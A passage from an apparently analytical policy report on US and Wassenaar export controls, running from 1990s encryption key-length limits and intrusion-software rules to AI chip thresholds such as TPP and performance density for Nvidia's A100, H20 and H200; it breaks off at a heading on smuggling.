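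That month Blaze, Diffie and five other cryptographers and computer scientists estimated what such attacks would cost people with better equipment. The table gives some of their figures for late 1995. The first row is for borrowed time on ordinary computers, the second is for programmable chips that anyone could buy, and the others are for custom chips.

| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a 40-bit key | Time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed for protection |
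|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker | Tiny | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use. For new systems they recommended 90 bits, adding about 14 bits to cover 20 years of progress in computing, at one bit every 18 months. The Business Software Alliance, whose members wanted looser controls, paid for the meeting behind the report. But the calculations are simple enough for anyone to repeat, and EFF later tested one of them by building a machine. EFF spent slightly less than $250,000, and its machine needed an average of 4.7 days to search for a 56-bit DES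 key, nearly 40 times longer than the three hours Blaze and colleagues had projected for $300,000. Part of the gap comes from one-time research and design, which took up most of EFF's budget according to Rambus, which now owns the firm that designed the machine. The projection was too optimistic for a first attempt, but the conclusion that a modest organization could break DES was right.

The same figures suggest that no key length could have satisfied both sides. At 70 bits, a company with $10 million would need about 68 days per key, which would deter most thieves. An intelligence agency with $300 million would need more than two days per key, which might be acceptable for one important message but not for thousands. At 40 bits, the agency could read almost anything immediately, but so could many other people. Many observers assumed that the NSA could break whatever it allowed companies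 to export, and concluded that exportable encryption must be inadequate. The National Research Council committee noted that this reasoning rules out any agreed limit.

### 56 bits in exchange for key recovery

The committee recommended a higher limit anyway. It wanted the government to relax the controls without abolishing them, make 56-bit DES easy to export, and raise the limit periodically as technology advanced. The National Research Council forecast in the same report that DES would probably be "good enough" for most purposes for another decade, because only highly motivated and well-funded organizations could break it. The committee would also have let approved companies obtain stronger products if they agreed to hand over decrypted text in response to a lawful request.

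The Clinton administration accepted 56-bit encryption but tied the new limit to a means of government access. By late 1996, the public breaks had made 40-bit products hard to defend, but law enforcement and intelligence officials still wanted to be able to read encrypted messages. On December 30, the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all encryption from the munitions list except items made for military use. A Commerce rule in the Federal Register (1996) put the removed items on the Commerce Control List and tied the 56-bit limit to key recovery. In a key-recovery system, an approved agent can supply a spare key, or the information needed to reconstruct one, so that officials with legal authority can read a message without the user's help.

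Under the new rule, a company could export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years if it submitted a plan to develop or market products with key recovery. The Commerce Department reviewed progress against the plan's milestones every six months and could refuse to renew the permission. It considered factors such as the scale of the company's research and how soon the company would name a recovery agent. Whether a company could export a 56-bit product therefore depended on the department's judgment of its business plans as well as on key length. Mass-market programs with 40-bit keys needed no such plan and could get through review in seven days.

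The move to Commerce did not give software makers all they had hoped for, because President Clinton's order exempted encryption from the department's usual procedures on foreign availability. The order stated that exports could harm national security even if foreign firms sold comparable products, and that the government could not publicly discuss the facts about foreign availability without revealing secrets.

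Key recovery also made American products harder to sell. In 1998 a government advisory committee with members from industry reported that foreign competitors, and often foreign governments, were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. The committee thought these competitors and governments had misread the policy, perhaps on purpose. But a buyer who wanted to keep secrets from the US government had good reason to avoid a product designed to give that government access.

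### The breaking of DES and the 64-bit limit

EFF built its machine to rebut official claims that breaking a DES message would take months on networks of computers costing millions of dollars. In July 1998, the machine won a public contest by finding a DES key in less than three days. The previous record, set by tens of thousands of computers working together, was 39 days. The National Research Council had forecast that only well-funded organizations could do this before 2006, but a nonprofit did it two years after the forecast, on a budget smaller than that of many corporate departments. In January 1999, the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1999).

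In September 1998 the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length, with or without key recovery, to insurers, health and medical users, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. EFF's demonstration two months earlier probably added to the pressure, although the software industry had been complaining for years.

The administration then tried to get other countries to control more encryption. In December the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, or longer than 64 bits in mass-market products. The US envoy, David Aaron, said the deal went a long way toward "leveling the playing field for exporters", according to the USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998). Pressman's Reuters report, *U.S. gets its way on crypto controls*, described the limits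 as strict new controls that covered mass-market software for the first time. The German government called the same decision a relaxation. Its statement, published as *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), emphasized that the members had not endorsed key recovery.

Both accounts were partly right. The new limits were looser than the American rules, but they tightened controls in countries that had let mass-market encryption software be exported freely. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the development of internet standards, saw the change as a tightening and deplored it in its *1998 Statements on Cryptography*. By the cryptographers' 1996 estimates, a 64-bit key would stop a corporate department but not a big company.

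### What foreign firms were selling

If buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere, American controls would cost sales without protecting secrets. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) tried to find out how much was available. They updated a list that the security company Trusted Information Systems had kept from 1993 to 1997. They posted requests on nine newsgroups and mailing lists, went through trade publications and searched the web.

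The survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, compared with 656 in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, and Germany had 104. At least 167 of the products used ciphers stronger than DES, mostly triple DES, which applies DES three times. Iran, Russia and India were among the 35 countries.

The survey is good evidence that foreign programmers knew how to write strong encryption, but weaker evidence about what foreign buyers used. It counted products rather than sales, and only about a fifth of the products had one of the stronger ciphers. Americans for Computer Privacy, which favored looser controls, paid for part of the work. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be comparable in quality on average, based on those the surveyors had bought or downloaded over the years. In 1996 the National Research Council committee had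 noted that the surveyors had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than 10 percent of the products themselves. The committee read some of the foreign brochures and found several unsafe designs, though it did not believe that American security products were better on average.

A Commerce Department and NSA study of January 1996, by contrast, found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption. The two findings are compatible because most products on the survey's list did little except security, whereas the government study looked for products such as word processors and browsers with encryption built in. A foreign ministry or a careful bank could find strong encryption if it went looking, but most people used whatever came with their software, usually weak encryption from an American maker.

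Some foreign firms filled that gap. Brokat, founded in Stuttgart in 1994, sold German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than 10 percent of its revenue, so the limit had helped a foreign competitor enter a market much larger than the one for encryption. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold a product that routed web traffic from 40-bit export browsers through its own 128-bit software, which let users get around the limit without replacing their browsers.

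American firms also found legal ways around the controls. They could sell a foreign partner the source code of a program without encryption and let the partner add the encryption. RSA Data Security announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund encryption software written by Chinese government scientists.

### The liberalization of January 2000

By 1999 the administration was under pressure to loosen the controls. Committees in both the House and Senate had reported bills to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Programmers were challenging the rules in court on free-speech grounds. The European Union was considering letting encryption move freely among its members and some other countries, which would have left American exporters waiting for permission while their European competitors were not. The administration announced a new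 policy in September, and Commerce put it into effect on January 14, 2000.

The main change let companies export encryption of any key length to any non-government customer after a technical review, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000). The exceptions were seven countries that the United States classed as supporters of terrorism, their nationals, and others under sanctions. Sales to foreign governments still needed a license unless the product was "retail". Under the bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), officials decided whether a product was retail based on its functions, sales volume, distribution, how easily buyers could modify it, and how much support they needed.

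Key length now mainly affected the paperwork. Mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits came off the stricter part of the list once they had been reviewed, a change Wassenaar members had agreed to 13 months earlier. Products with longer keys needed a license exception, which carried conditions and in some cases required reports. If a product had already passed review, the company could lengthen its keys without another review, provided a corporate official certified in a letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed. Under the December 1996 rule, going from 40 bits to 56 had required a business plan and a commitment to key recovery.

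The government could still examine a product before export, receive reports on some sales afterward, and refuse licenses for sales to sensitive government buyers. A company could generally begin selling to non-government customers 30 days after filing a complete request, unless officials told it otherwise. Developers of source code that anyone could use without paying a royalty only had to email the bureau a copy or a web address.

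In October 2000 another Bureau of Export Administration notice titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private buyers for the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia. BIS later extended mass-market treatment to keys longer than 64 bits, after the Wassenaar members had dropped that limit.

### License Exception ENC today

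The license exception used to implement the 2000 policy, called ENC, still governs much of the trade in encryption. It covers hardware, software and technology, including tools for breaking encryption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* excludes exports to the countries under the strictest American restrictions. An exporter's other obligations depend on the product and the customer.

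For one group of products, the exporter files a classification request describing the encryption. The exporter can then ship immediately to a list of favored countries, and elsewhere after 30 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC*. After the 30 days, mass-market products in that group need no license exception. Exporters of more sensitive products, such as equipment that runs large networks, must also report their sales every six months.

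BIS still requires a license for some sales. Network equipment needs one if it is going to "more sensitive" government customers outside the favored countries. Encryption source code, quantum cryptography and tools for penetrating networks need one for any government customer outside those countries. Products with an open interface, which lets customers insert their own encryption, need one for every customer outside them. This last rule reflects the old concern about sockets, since reviewers of such a product cannot tell how strong its encryption will become.

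ENC has lasted far longer than any of the key-length limits. It works with large numbers of legal sellers because they mostly just have to provide information and can then sell. It is much less effective at keeping encryption from anyone, but the government had largely stopped trying to keep it from private customers.

### The weak modes left behind

Software makers complied with the limits of the 1990s by building weak "export" modes into the programs that protect web traffic. A browser and a server agree on a mode when they connect, and many servers kept accepting the weak ones long after the law stopped requiring them.

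In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks that exploited this, FREAK in March and Logjam in May. In each, an attacker who could interfere with a connection could push it into an export mode, even if it could have used strong encryption, and then break the 512-bit keys that the old rules had allowed for key exchange. FREAK targeted RSA key exchange, and Bassill, a security blogger, described Logjam as doing the same to Diffie-Hellman, another common method.

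*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, demonstrated Logjam against the most common set of export parameters. The attack worked against 80 percent of the servers that still supported the mode, and the abstract put the exposed sites at 7 percent of the million most popular websites with encrypted connections. Because so many servers shared the same parameters, an attacker could do most of the computing once and reuse the results. In response, browser makers began to reject such short keys.

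These figures measure how many sites were open to attack, and nobody knows how many attackers exploited the weakness. Engineers share the blame, since they could have removed the export modes at any time after 2000. But the modes would not have existed without the controls, and they put Americans at risk along with everyone else. Bhargavan, one of the discoverers, warned other researchers that obsolete cryptography can cause harm decades later.

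### Whether the delay was worth it

Defenders of the controls can reply that critics should judge them by whether they delayed strong encryption, since that was the aim. In 1996 the committee agreed that the controls had slowed its use abroad. American firms accounted for more than half of world sales in information technology, and the controls clearly limited what they sold, while few foreign firms built encryption into general products. Intelligence agencies depended on picking out interesting messages from huge volumes of unencrypted traffic, so even a few years when most people did not encrypt could be valuable. The committee wanted to keep some controls partly to "buy time" for the agencies to adapt.

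It is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Encryption was also little used in the United States, where it was legal at any strength, which suggests that many people did not care enough about security. But the comparison is imperfect because the export rules had also weakened the products that Americans used. The committee thought that both causes probably contributed.

The controls also had the least effect on some of the most important targets. Major powers generally used their own encryption, some of it unbreakable in practice, and the governments most hostile to the United States were the least reluctant to pirate American software. The delay mainly affected companies, private citizens and governments without much expertise of their own. Their messages could still be useful to American intelligence, but weak encryption also exposed these users to thieves and other spies.

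The public record can't show whether the intelligence gained justified the controls, because the evidence about what agencies learned is classified. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had clearances to see such material, and the committee still favored relaxing the controls. Its judgment is probably the best outside evidence available, and it supports the limited claim that the controls likely delayed strong encryption in everyday software by several years, helped by the fact that American software was dominant and many users didn't care about security. That advantage was already shrinking in 1996, when the committee warned that foreign customers who did care might stop accepting weak encryption to get better American software.

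## Describing software by what it does: intrusion tools and early AI entries

Officials could define controls on computers by speed and on encryption by key length, but software for breaking into other people's devices has no comparable measure of how dangerous it is. When the Wassenaar members decided to control this software in December 2013, they therefore had to describe in words what it does. The entries came from French and British proposals, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*. The main target was spyware that companies sell to governments, sometimes called "state trojans", as Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) explains.

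### The 2013 wording

The entries depend on a definition of "intrusion software", which appears in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). A program has to meet two conditions:

1. Its makers specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". These are techniques for running code safely, such as shuffling a program's position in memory so that an attacker can't predict it.
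2. It extracts data from a device, changes data there, or diverts a program from its normal path so that the device carries out instructions from outside.

The definition excludes debuggers, tools for working out how a program was built, copy-protection software, and software that owners install to track or recover their equipment.

Having defined intrusion software, the members did not control it. They controlled the things around it, which the American list numbers as follows:

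- **4A005:** systems and equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
- **4D004:** software specially designed for the same purposes.
- **4E001.c:** technology for developing intrusion software.

A control on the malicious programs themselves would have hindered researchers who send each other samples, and it would have covered a victim who took an infected laptop abroad. The members therefore applied the control to the operator's console and left out the program on the victim's phone. Access Now, a digital rights group, said this separation between the definition and the controlled items was partly why people understood the controls so poorly. The technology entry made the controls even harder to understand, because it covered the know-how for writing the programs that the other two entries left out.

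### Three test cases

Commercial spyware fits the wording well. The Milan company Hacking Team sold governments Galileo, a product for remotely controlling other people's devices. Such products typically put a hidden program on the target's phone that copies messages and sends them to the customer. The hidden program is intrusion software, and the console that creates and directs it falls under 4A005 or 4D004.

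A penetration-testing tool fits almost as well. Companies hire testers to attack their own networks and report the holes. The tester's tool generates exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), gets them past the network's defenses and makes the target machines run outside instructions. Technically, spyware does much the same. The difference is that the network's owner has agreed to the test, which nobody can tell by examining the code. BIS confirmed in 2015 that the entries included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software.

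The hardest case is a researcher in Ohio who finds a flaw in a German company's program and writes to tell the company how an attacker could use it. That explanation can also be know-how for developing intrusion software. BIS read the technology entry as including "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", so the researcher could have needed a license to tell the company about the flaw. Publishing the details openly online would have needed no license, but criminals would have learned of the flaw at the same time as the company.

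Export officials like to judge a technology by its technical properties because this spares them from judging anyone's intent. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) argued that this approach fails for software, and the penetration-testing case supports this argument. A functional description can still identify spyware consoles, but it also covers a great deal of defensive work.

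### The American proposal of 2015

On May 20, 2015, BIS proposed requiring a license to export any of these items to any country except Canada, with almost no license exceptions. BIS would look favorably on sales to many subsidiaries of American companies, to commercial partners in certain allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would presumptively deny a license for anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw still unknown to the software's maker.

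This would have been a serious problem for penetration testers. A product that lets users add their own exploits can run a zero-day exploit as easily as an old one, much as an open interface lets customers insert encryption of any strength. Applicants would have had to explain how they kept such abilities out of a product and hand over parts of the source code if BIS asked.

BIS acknowledged that it did not know what effect the rule would have. The law let it skip public comment, but it asked for comments anyway and received almost 300. BIS later grouped the objections into three categories (Federal Register, 2021). Commenters thought that the entries covered far more than their drafters intended, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the technology control could cripple research.

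Security companies had a commercial reason to object, but some supporters of spyware controls objected too. Joint comments published by EFF (2015) documented human rights abuses that surveillance exports had made easier, and warned that the proposal would also affect important research and testing tools. Experts involved in the Wassenaar negotiations told Just Security that they had wanted to curb trade in systems for spreading and running intrusion software, including large commercial surveillance programs. They had not meant to control rootkits or exploits, which researchers often use legitimately, but BIS had singled out those capabilities for denial.

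The Electronic Frontier Foundation also pointed out that Britain had implemented the same agreement without trying to control exploits or vulnerability reports. BIS had largely copied the Wassenaar text, so much of the difference came from how BIS interpreted it. Governments have more room to interpret a description of what software does than a numerical threshold.

### The 2017 exemptions

BIS decided not to amend its proposal. Instead, American negotiators returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 and obtained three significant changes, which the members published in December 2017.

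One change to the entries on intrusion software substituted "command and control" for "operation" and "communication with", because the new phrase better describes an attacker directing a hidden program. The phrase already appears in Wassenaar Arrangement slides on list changes between 2012 and 2016, so the members had probably agreed on it before the other two changes. Another change exempted products that only deliver basic software updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator.

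The change that mattered most to researchers removed two activities from the technology entry. "Vulnerability disclosure" means finding a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for cleaning up after it. The Ohio researcher could now write to the German company without a license.

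Both exemptions depend on who receives the information, and the one for disclosure also depends on why it is shared. The members started with a purely technical description and later added purpose to it, as Bratus's argument would suggest. But the exemptions cover only part of what researchers do, since some share exploits to study methods of attack in general rather than to fix a particular flaw. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, a 2019 journal article on the dispute, concluded that framing controls on offensive security tools still posed many difficult problems.

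### License Exception ACE

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the revised entries to the American list in an October 2021 rule that took effect on March 7, 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Its press release, *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021), presented the rule as a tightening. The rule did create new controls, but a new license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), made them much looser than those BIS had proposed in 2015.

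An exporter who wants to use ACE has to check four things:

1. **The destination.** ACE is not available for the countries under the strictest American restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea.
2. **Government customers.** ACE generally excludes governments in Country Group D, which covers countries that raise concerns about national security or weapons proliferation, or that are under a US arms embargo. Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus are in this group, but exporters may still supply their national incident-response teams and send evidence of certain attacks to their police and courts.
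3. **Private customers.** ACE also excludes most private customers in the countries of national security concern and those under arms embargoes, such as China. It makes exceptions for American subsidiaries, financial firms, insurers and medical institutions, and for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.
4. **The use.** ACE is never available if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with or spy on a system without the permission of its owner, operator or administrator.

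The table applies these rules to hypothetical exports, assuming the tools have no encryption features that would put them under other entries. Under the 2015 proposal, every export in the table would have needed a license.

| Export | License under the 2021 rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing tool to a French manufacturer for its own network | No | ACE applies |
| The same tool to a private bank in China | No | ACE favors financial firms |
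| The same tool to a private manufacturer in China | Yes | ACE excludes most private customers there |
| Spyware console to a German police force for secret phone searches | Yes | The phones' owners have not given permission |
| Written report of a flaw to a Chinese software company so that it can fix the flaw | No | The technology entry exempts vulnerability disclosure |

The testing tool and the spyware console may work the same way, but ACE distinguishes them by whether the system's owner has given permission, so the exporter has to know what the customer will do. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) concluded that ACE depends so heavily on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports.

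BIS expected ACE to cover most of the trade under the new intrusion entries, estimating that about 1,010 shipments a year would qualify and 50 would need a license. These figures are weak evidence, because the entries did not yet exist and BIS had to extrapolate from broad trade statistics instead of using export records. BIS expected 170 new license applications a year, 50 for these shipments and 120 for shipments under older entries that the rule also affected, and put their total cost at $2,520. That figure covers half an hour of form-filling per application at $30 an hour, but not the time exporters would spend working out whether they needed to apply.

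The 2021 rule drew only 12 comments, which suggests that the exemptions and ACE had met most of the earlier objections. One commenter called the cost estimate a gross underestimate but gave no other figure. Another warned that companies would have to check for government ties before talking to foreign researchers, including those who report flaws for a reward. BIS agreed in its final rule (Federal Register, 2022) that some checks would be necessary but kept the restriction, since a hostile government could otherwise get the tools through someone acting on its behalf. It also declined to widen the disclosure exemption, replying that many of the activities researchers worried about were not controlled, and promised to explain this in a published FAQ.

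Intrusion tools with certain encryption features fall under the encryption entries, where exporters can use License Exception ENC. A seller could therefore have avoided ACE's condition about the owner's permission by adding encryption to a tool. In the final rule, BIS closed this loophole by adding the same condition to ENC for the relevant tools.

### Whether spyware sales fell

A well-written entry does little if the government that applies it approves the sales, as Hacking Team's case shows. In April 2015, Italy's economic ministry gave the company a general license to sell Galileo in 46 countries without asking for further approval. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among those countries. Motherboard's *Hacking Team Has Lost Its License to Export Spyware* reports that leaked emails showed the company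 had lobbied hard in private for permission to export.

About a year later, the ministry revoked the license, which had two years left to run (*Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed*, 2016). According to Sophos, the ministry knew that the company had exported to Egypt, Kazakhstan, Vietnam and four other countries in 2015, and it cited changed political conditions in one of the seven. Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* linked the decision to press scrutiny after hackers exposed the company's files, and to strained relations with Egypt after the Italian student Giulio Regeni was tortured and killed there. Hacking Team could still sell within the European Union and expected individual licenses for sales elsewhere. The control gave Italy the power to stop exports, which it used only after the leak and the diplomatic crisis.

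European Union member states, which control a wider range of surveillance products, also refuse few applications. In 2024, they granted 293 licenses for cyber-surveillance items and denied 13, or about 4 percent of the applications they decided. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives 330 licenses and 20 denials for 2023, a refusal rate of about 6 percent. Most of the 2024 applications were for telecommunications interception systems, and only 18 were for intrusion software, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

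The controls may have had some effect despite the low refusal rate, since some companies may not have applied because they expected a refusal, and officials may have attached conditions to the licenses they granted. But license counts don't measure total sales, and they leave out companies that sell from outside the EU. The evidence shows that governments could identify these products and license their export, but not that less spyware reached abusive governments.

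### The first entries for AI software

BIS had the same trouble describing what to control when it turned to AI. In November 2018, three months after the Export Control Reform Act required officials to identify emerging technologies, BIS asked the public to help choose and define them. Its list of candidates included AI as a whole field, including neural networks, computer vision and speech processing. An entry that broad would have covered much of the software industry, and BIS did not adopt one.

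In January 2020, BIS instead listed software for one specific job, analyzing satellite and aerial images. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) saw no direct connection between the new control and the emerging-technology effort. The entry, 0D521 No. 1, appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). It covered geospatial imagery software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI system widely used to recognize images. The software also had to do all of the following:

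1. Give users a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to produce examples of what the network should and should not find.
2. Adjust the positive examples to a standard scale, color and rotation.
3. Train the network on both kinds of example.
4. Use the trained network to find objects in new images by matching their rotational pattern with that of the positive examples.

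The entry required a license for every country except Canada, but BIS did not expect it to increase the number of applications much. The wording was so specific that a developer could avoid the requirement by dropping any one feature, for example by replacing the graphical interface with typed commands or using another kind of neural network. The entry also would not have covered a trained network exported without the training software, although the trained network is the part that finds the vehicles.

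The intrusion-software definition, by contrast, isn't limited to a particular product or method of attack. The 2017 renegotiation left it in place, and BIS was still using it in 2021. But because it was so broad, keeping ordinary security work free of the controls took years of negotiation and a set of exemptions. The geospatial entry was narrow enough to leave almost everyone unaffected from the start, but developers could easily move to software it didn't cover. Officials who define AI models by their capabilities face the same choice between a broad definition and a narrow one.

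BIS had put the geospatial entry in a temporary class created in 2012 for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. Entries in this class expire after one year unless BIS extends them. It may do so only if the United States has proposed a shared control to the relevant international group, and BIS planned to propose one for the geospatial software at Wassenaar. In January 2021 it extended the control to January 6, 2022, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021). Without another extension or a permanent entry, the software would then become EAR99.

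## Preventing products designed to fall under the threshold: AI chips

AI chips, unlike intrusion software, have published speed ratings, so BIS could go back to using a numerical threshold. But chip designers can then make products that fall just under it. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, did this twice by slowing down an existing chip, and sold the slower versions legally to Chinese customers. Other buyers got faster chips through smugglers or rented them in data centers outside China. BIS has rewritten the control several times in response, most recently in November 2026.

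### The 2022 test

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that divide up the work and constantly exchange results. A chip's value for training therefore depends on how fast it calculates and how fast it communicates. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new entry, 3A090, that tested for both. A chip needed a license for China if it met two conditions:

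1. **Processing.** Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more. A chip that did 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second just met this condition, as did one that did 600 trillion 8-bit operations.
2. **Interconnect.** It could exchange data with other chips, not counting working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

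BIS would presumptively deny most applications. It issued the rule without asking for public comment first, because it considered the matter urgent.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI, scored 4,992 on processing and had a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS had probably chosen the thresholds with it in mind. But the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia had to get under only one of them. In November 2022, about a month after the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It then made a Chinese version of its next chip, the H100. This version, the H800, had its link speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and, like the A800, didn't need a license.

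Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. A year later, BIS wrote that it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it controlled.

### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023, about 11 months after the A800 appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the interconnect test with two measures that still define the entry.

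Total processing performance (TPP) is a tidier version of the 2022 processing score:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. AI models consist largely of such operations. The formula includes the 2 because data sheets count each multiply-and-add as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, exporters use the highest result. They do not count the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

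Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters, counting only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS added it because a buyer could otherwise get around a limit on TPP by buying more, smaller chips. If a manufacturer split the A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the same density as the A100, so it would still need a license. Splitting the A100 into four would avoid the license requirement, because each chip would fall below 1,600, the lowest TPP the entry covers.

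Paragraph a of the entry covers the most powerful chips, and paragraph b covers weaker data-center chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. Exporters could send paragraph b chips to China under a license exception if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days. Most gaming chips are exempt because the entry leaves out chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers.

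The table applies the tests to the A100 and to the H20, the chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. The figure for the H20's speed comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

| | A100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 148 |
| TPP | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Die area | 826 mm² | 814 mm² |
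| Performance density | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91 |
| 3A090.a: TPP of at least 4,800 | Yes | No |
| 3A090.a: TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | Yes | No, density too low |
| 3A090.b: TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92 | No, above the range | No, TPP too low by 32 |
| 3A090.b: TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to 5.92 | No, above the range | No, density too low by 0.29 |
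| Result | License needed for China | Outside the entry |

### The H20

The H20 fell below one threshold by about 1 percent and another by 9 percent. The research firm SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. Nvidia achieved this partly by using a large die and disabling much of it. The H20 has 78 working processor blocks out of 144 on the full die, but the density formula counts the whole area, so the disabled part lowered the chip's score.

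The H20 was strong in the areas the new rule did not measure. Its link ran at 900 gigabytes per second, 50 percent above the 2022 limit, so Nvidia had restored the link speed it cut from the A800. It also read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100. Memory speed matters especially when a model is answering users, because the chip has to keep reading the model's weights.

Still, the 2023 rule reduced the performance available to Chinese buyers much more than the 2022 rule had. The A800 kept all of the A100's processing speed, whereas the H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's TPP. Designing a chip to fall under a threshold is legal, and the product can be acceptable if officials chose the right measures and set the threshold at the right level. The H20 also shows why BIS could not rely on Adjusted Peak Performance, the older measure for computers. It does only about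 one trillion 64-bit operations per second, so it would rate less than 1 weighted teraflop against a threshold of 70.

In 2023 BIS considered a different kind of control. It asked for proposals for chips that could work together at full speed in groups of, for example, up to 256, but could send almost no data outside the group. BIS would exempt these chips from the entry. This approach would target the large clusters that train the most advanced models, whereas a limit on each chip leaves buyers free to buy more chips.

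### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia sold the redesigned chips openly, so nobody had to detect them. Even so, the government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, about 17 months after its specifications became public. It notified Nvidia directly that the H20 now needed a license for China, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The notice extended controls to chips outside the published entry without a new rule.

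The restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the way for a much faster chip, the H200. It has the same processing speed as the H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, but more and better memory, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips going from the United States to China if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026)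 estimated that proposed changes to the controls could shrink the performance gap they create from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. That reduction, by a factor of about 6.7, almost exactly matches the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's.

This time the threshold followed the products. AMD's MI325X, which BIS gives as an example of an eligible chip, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. BIS also made it harder to design new chips to fit:

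- The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- The exporter has to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch.
- An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States.

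The last condition limits quantity, which the thresholds in 3A090 never did. Oddly, under the policy a Chinese company could now get case-by-case review for H200s it wanted to use in China, but BIS still presumptively denied the same chips to that company's data center in Malaysia.

### Smuggling

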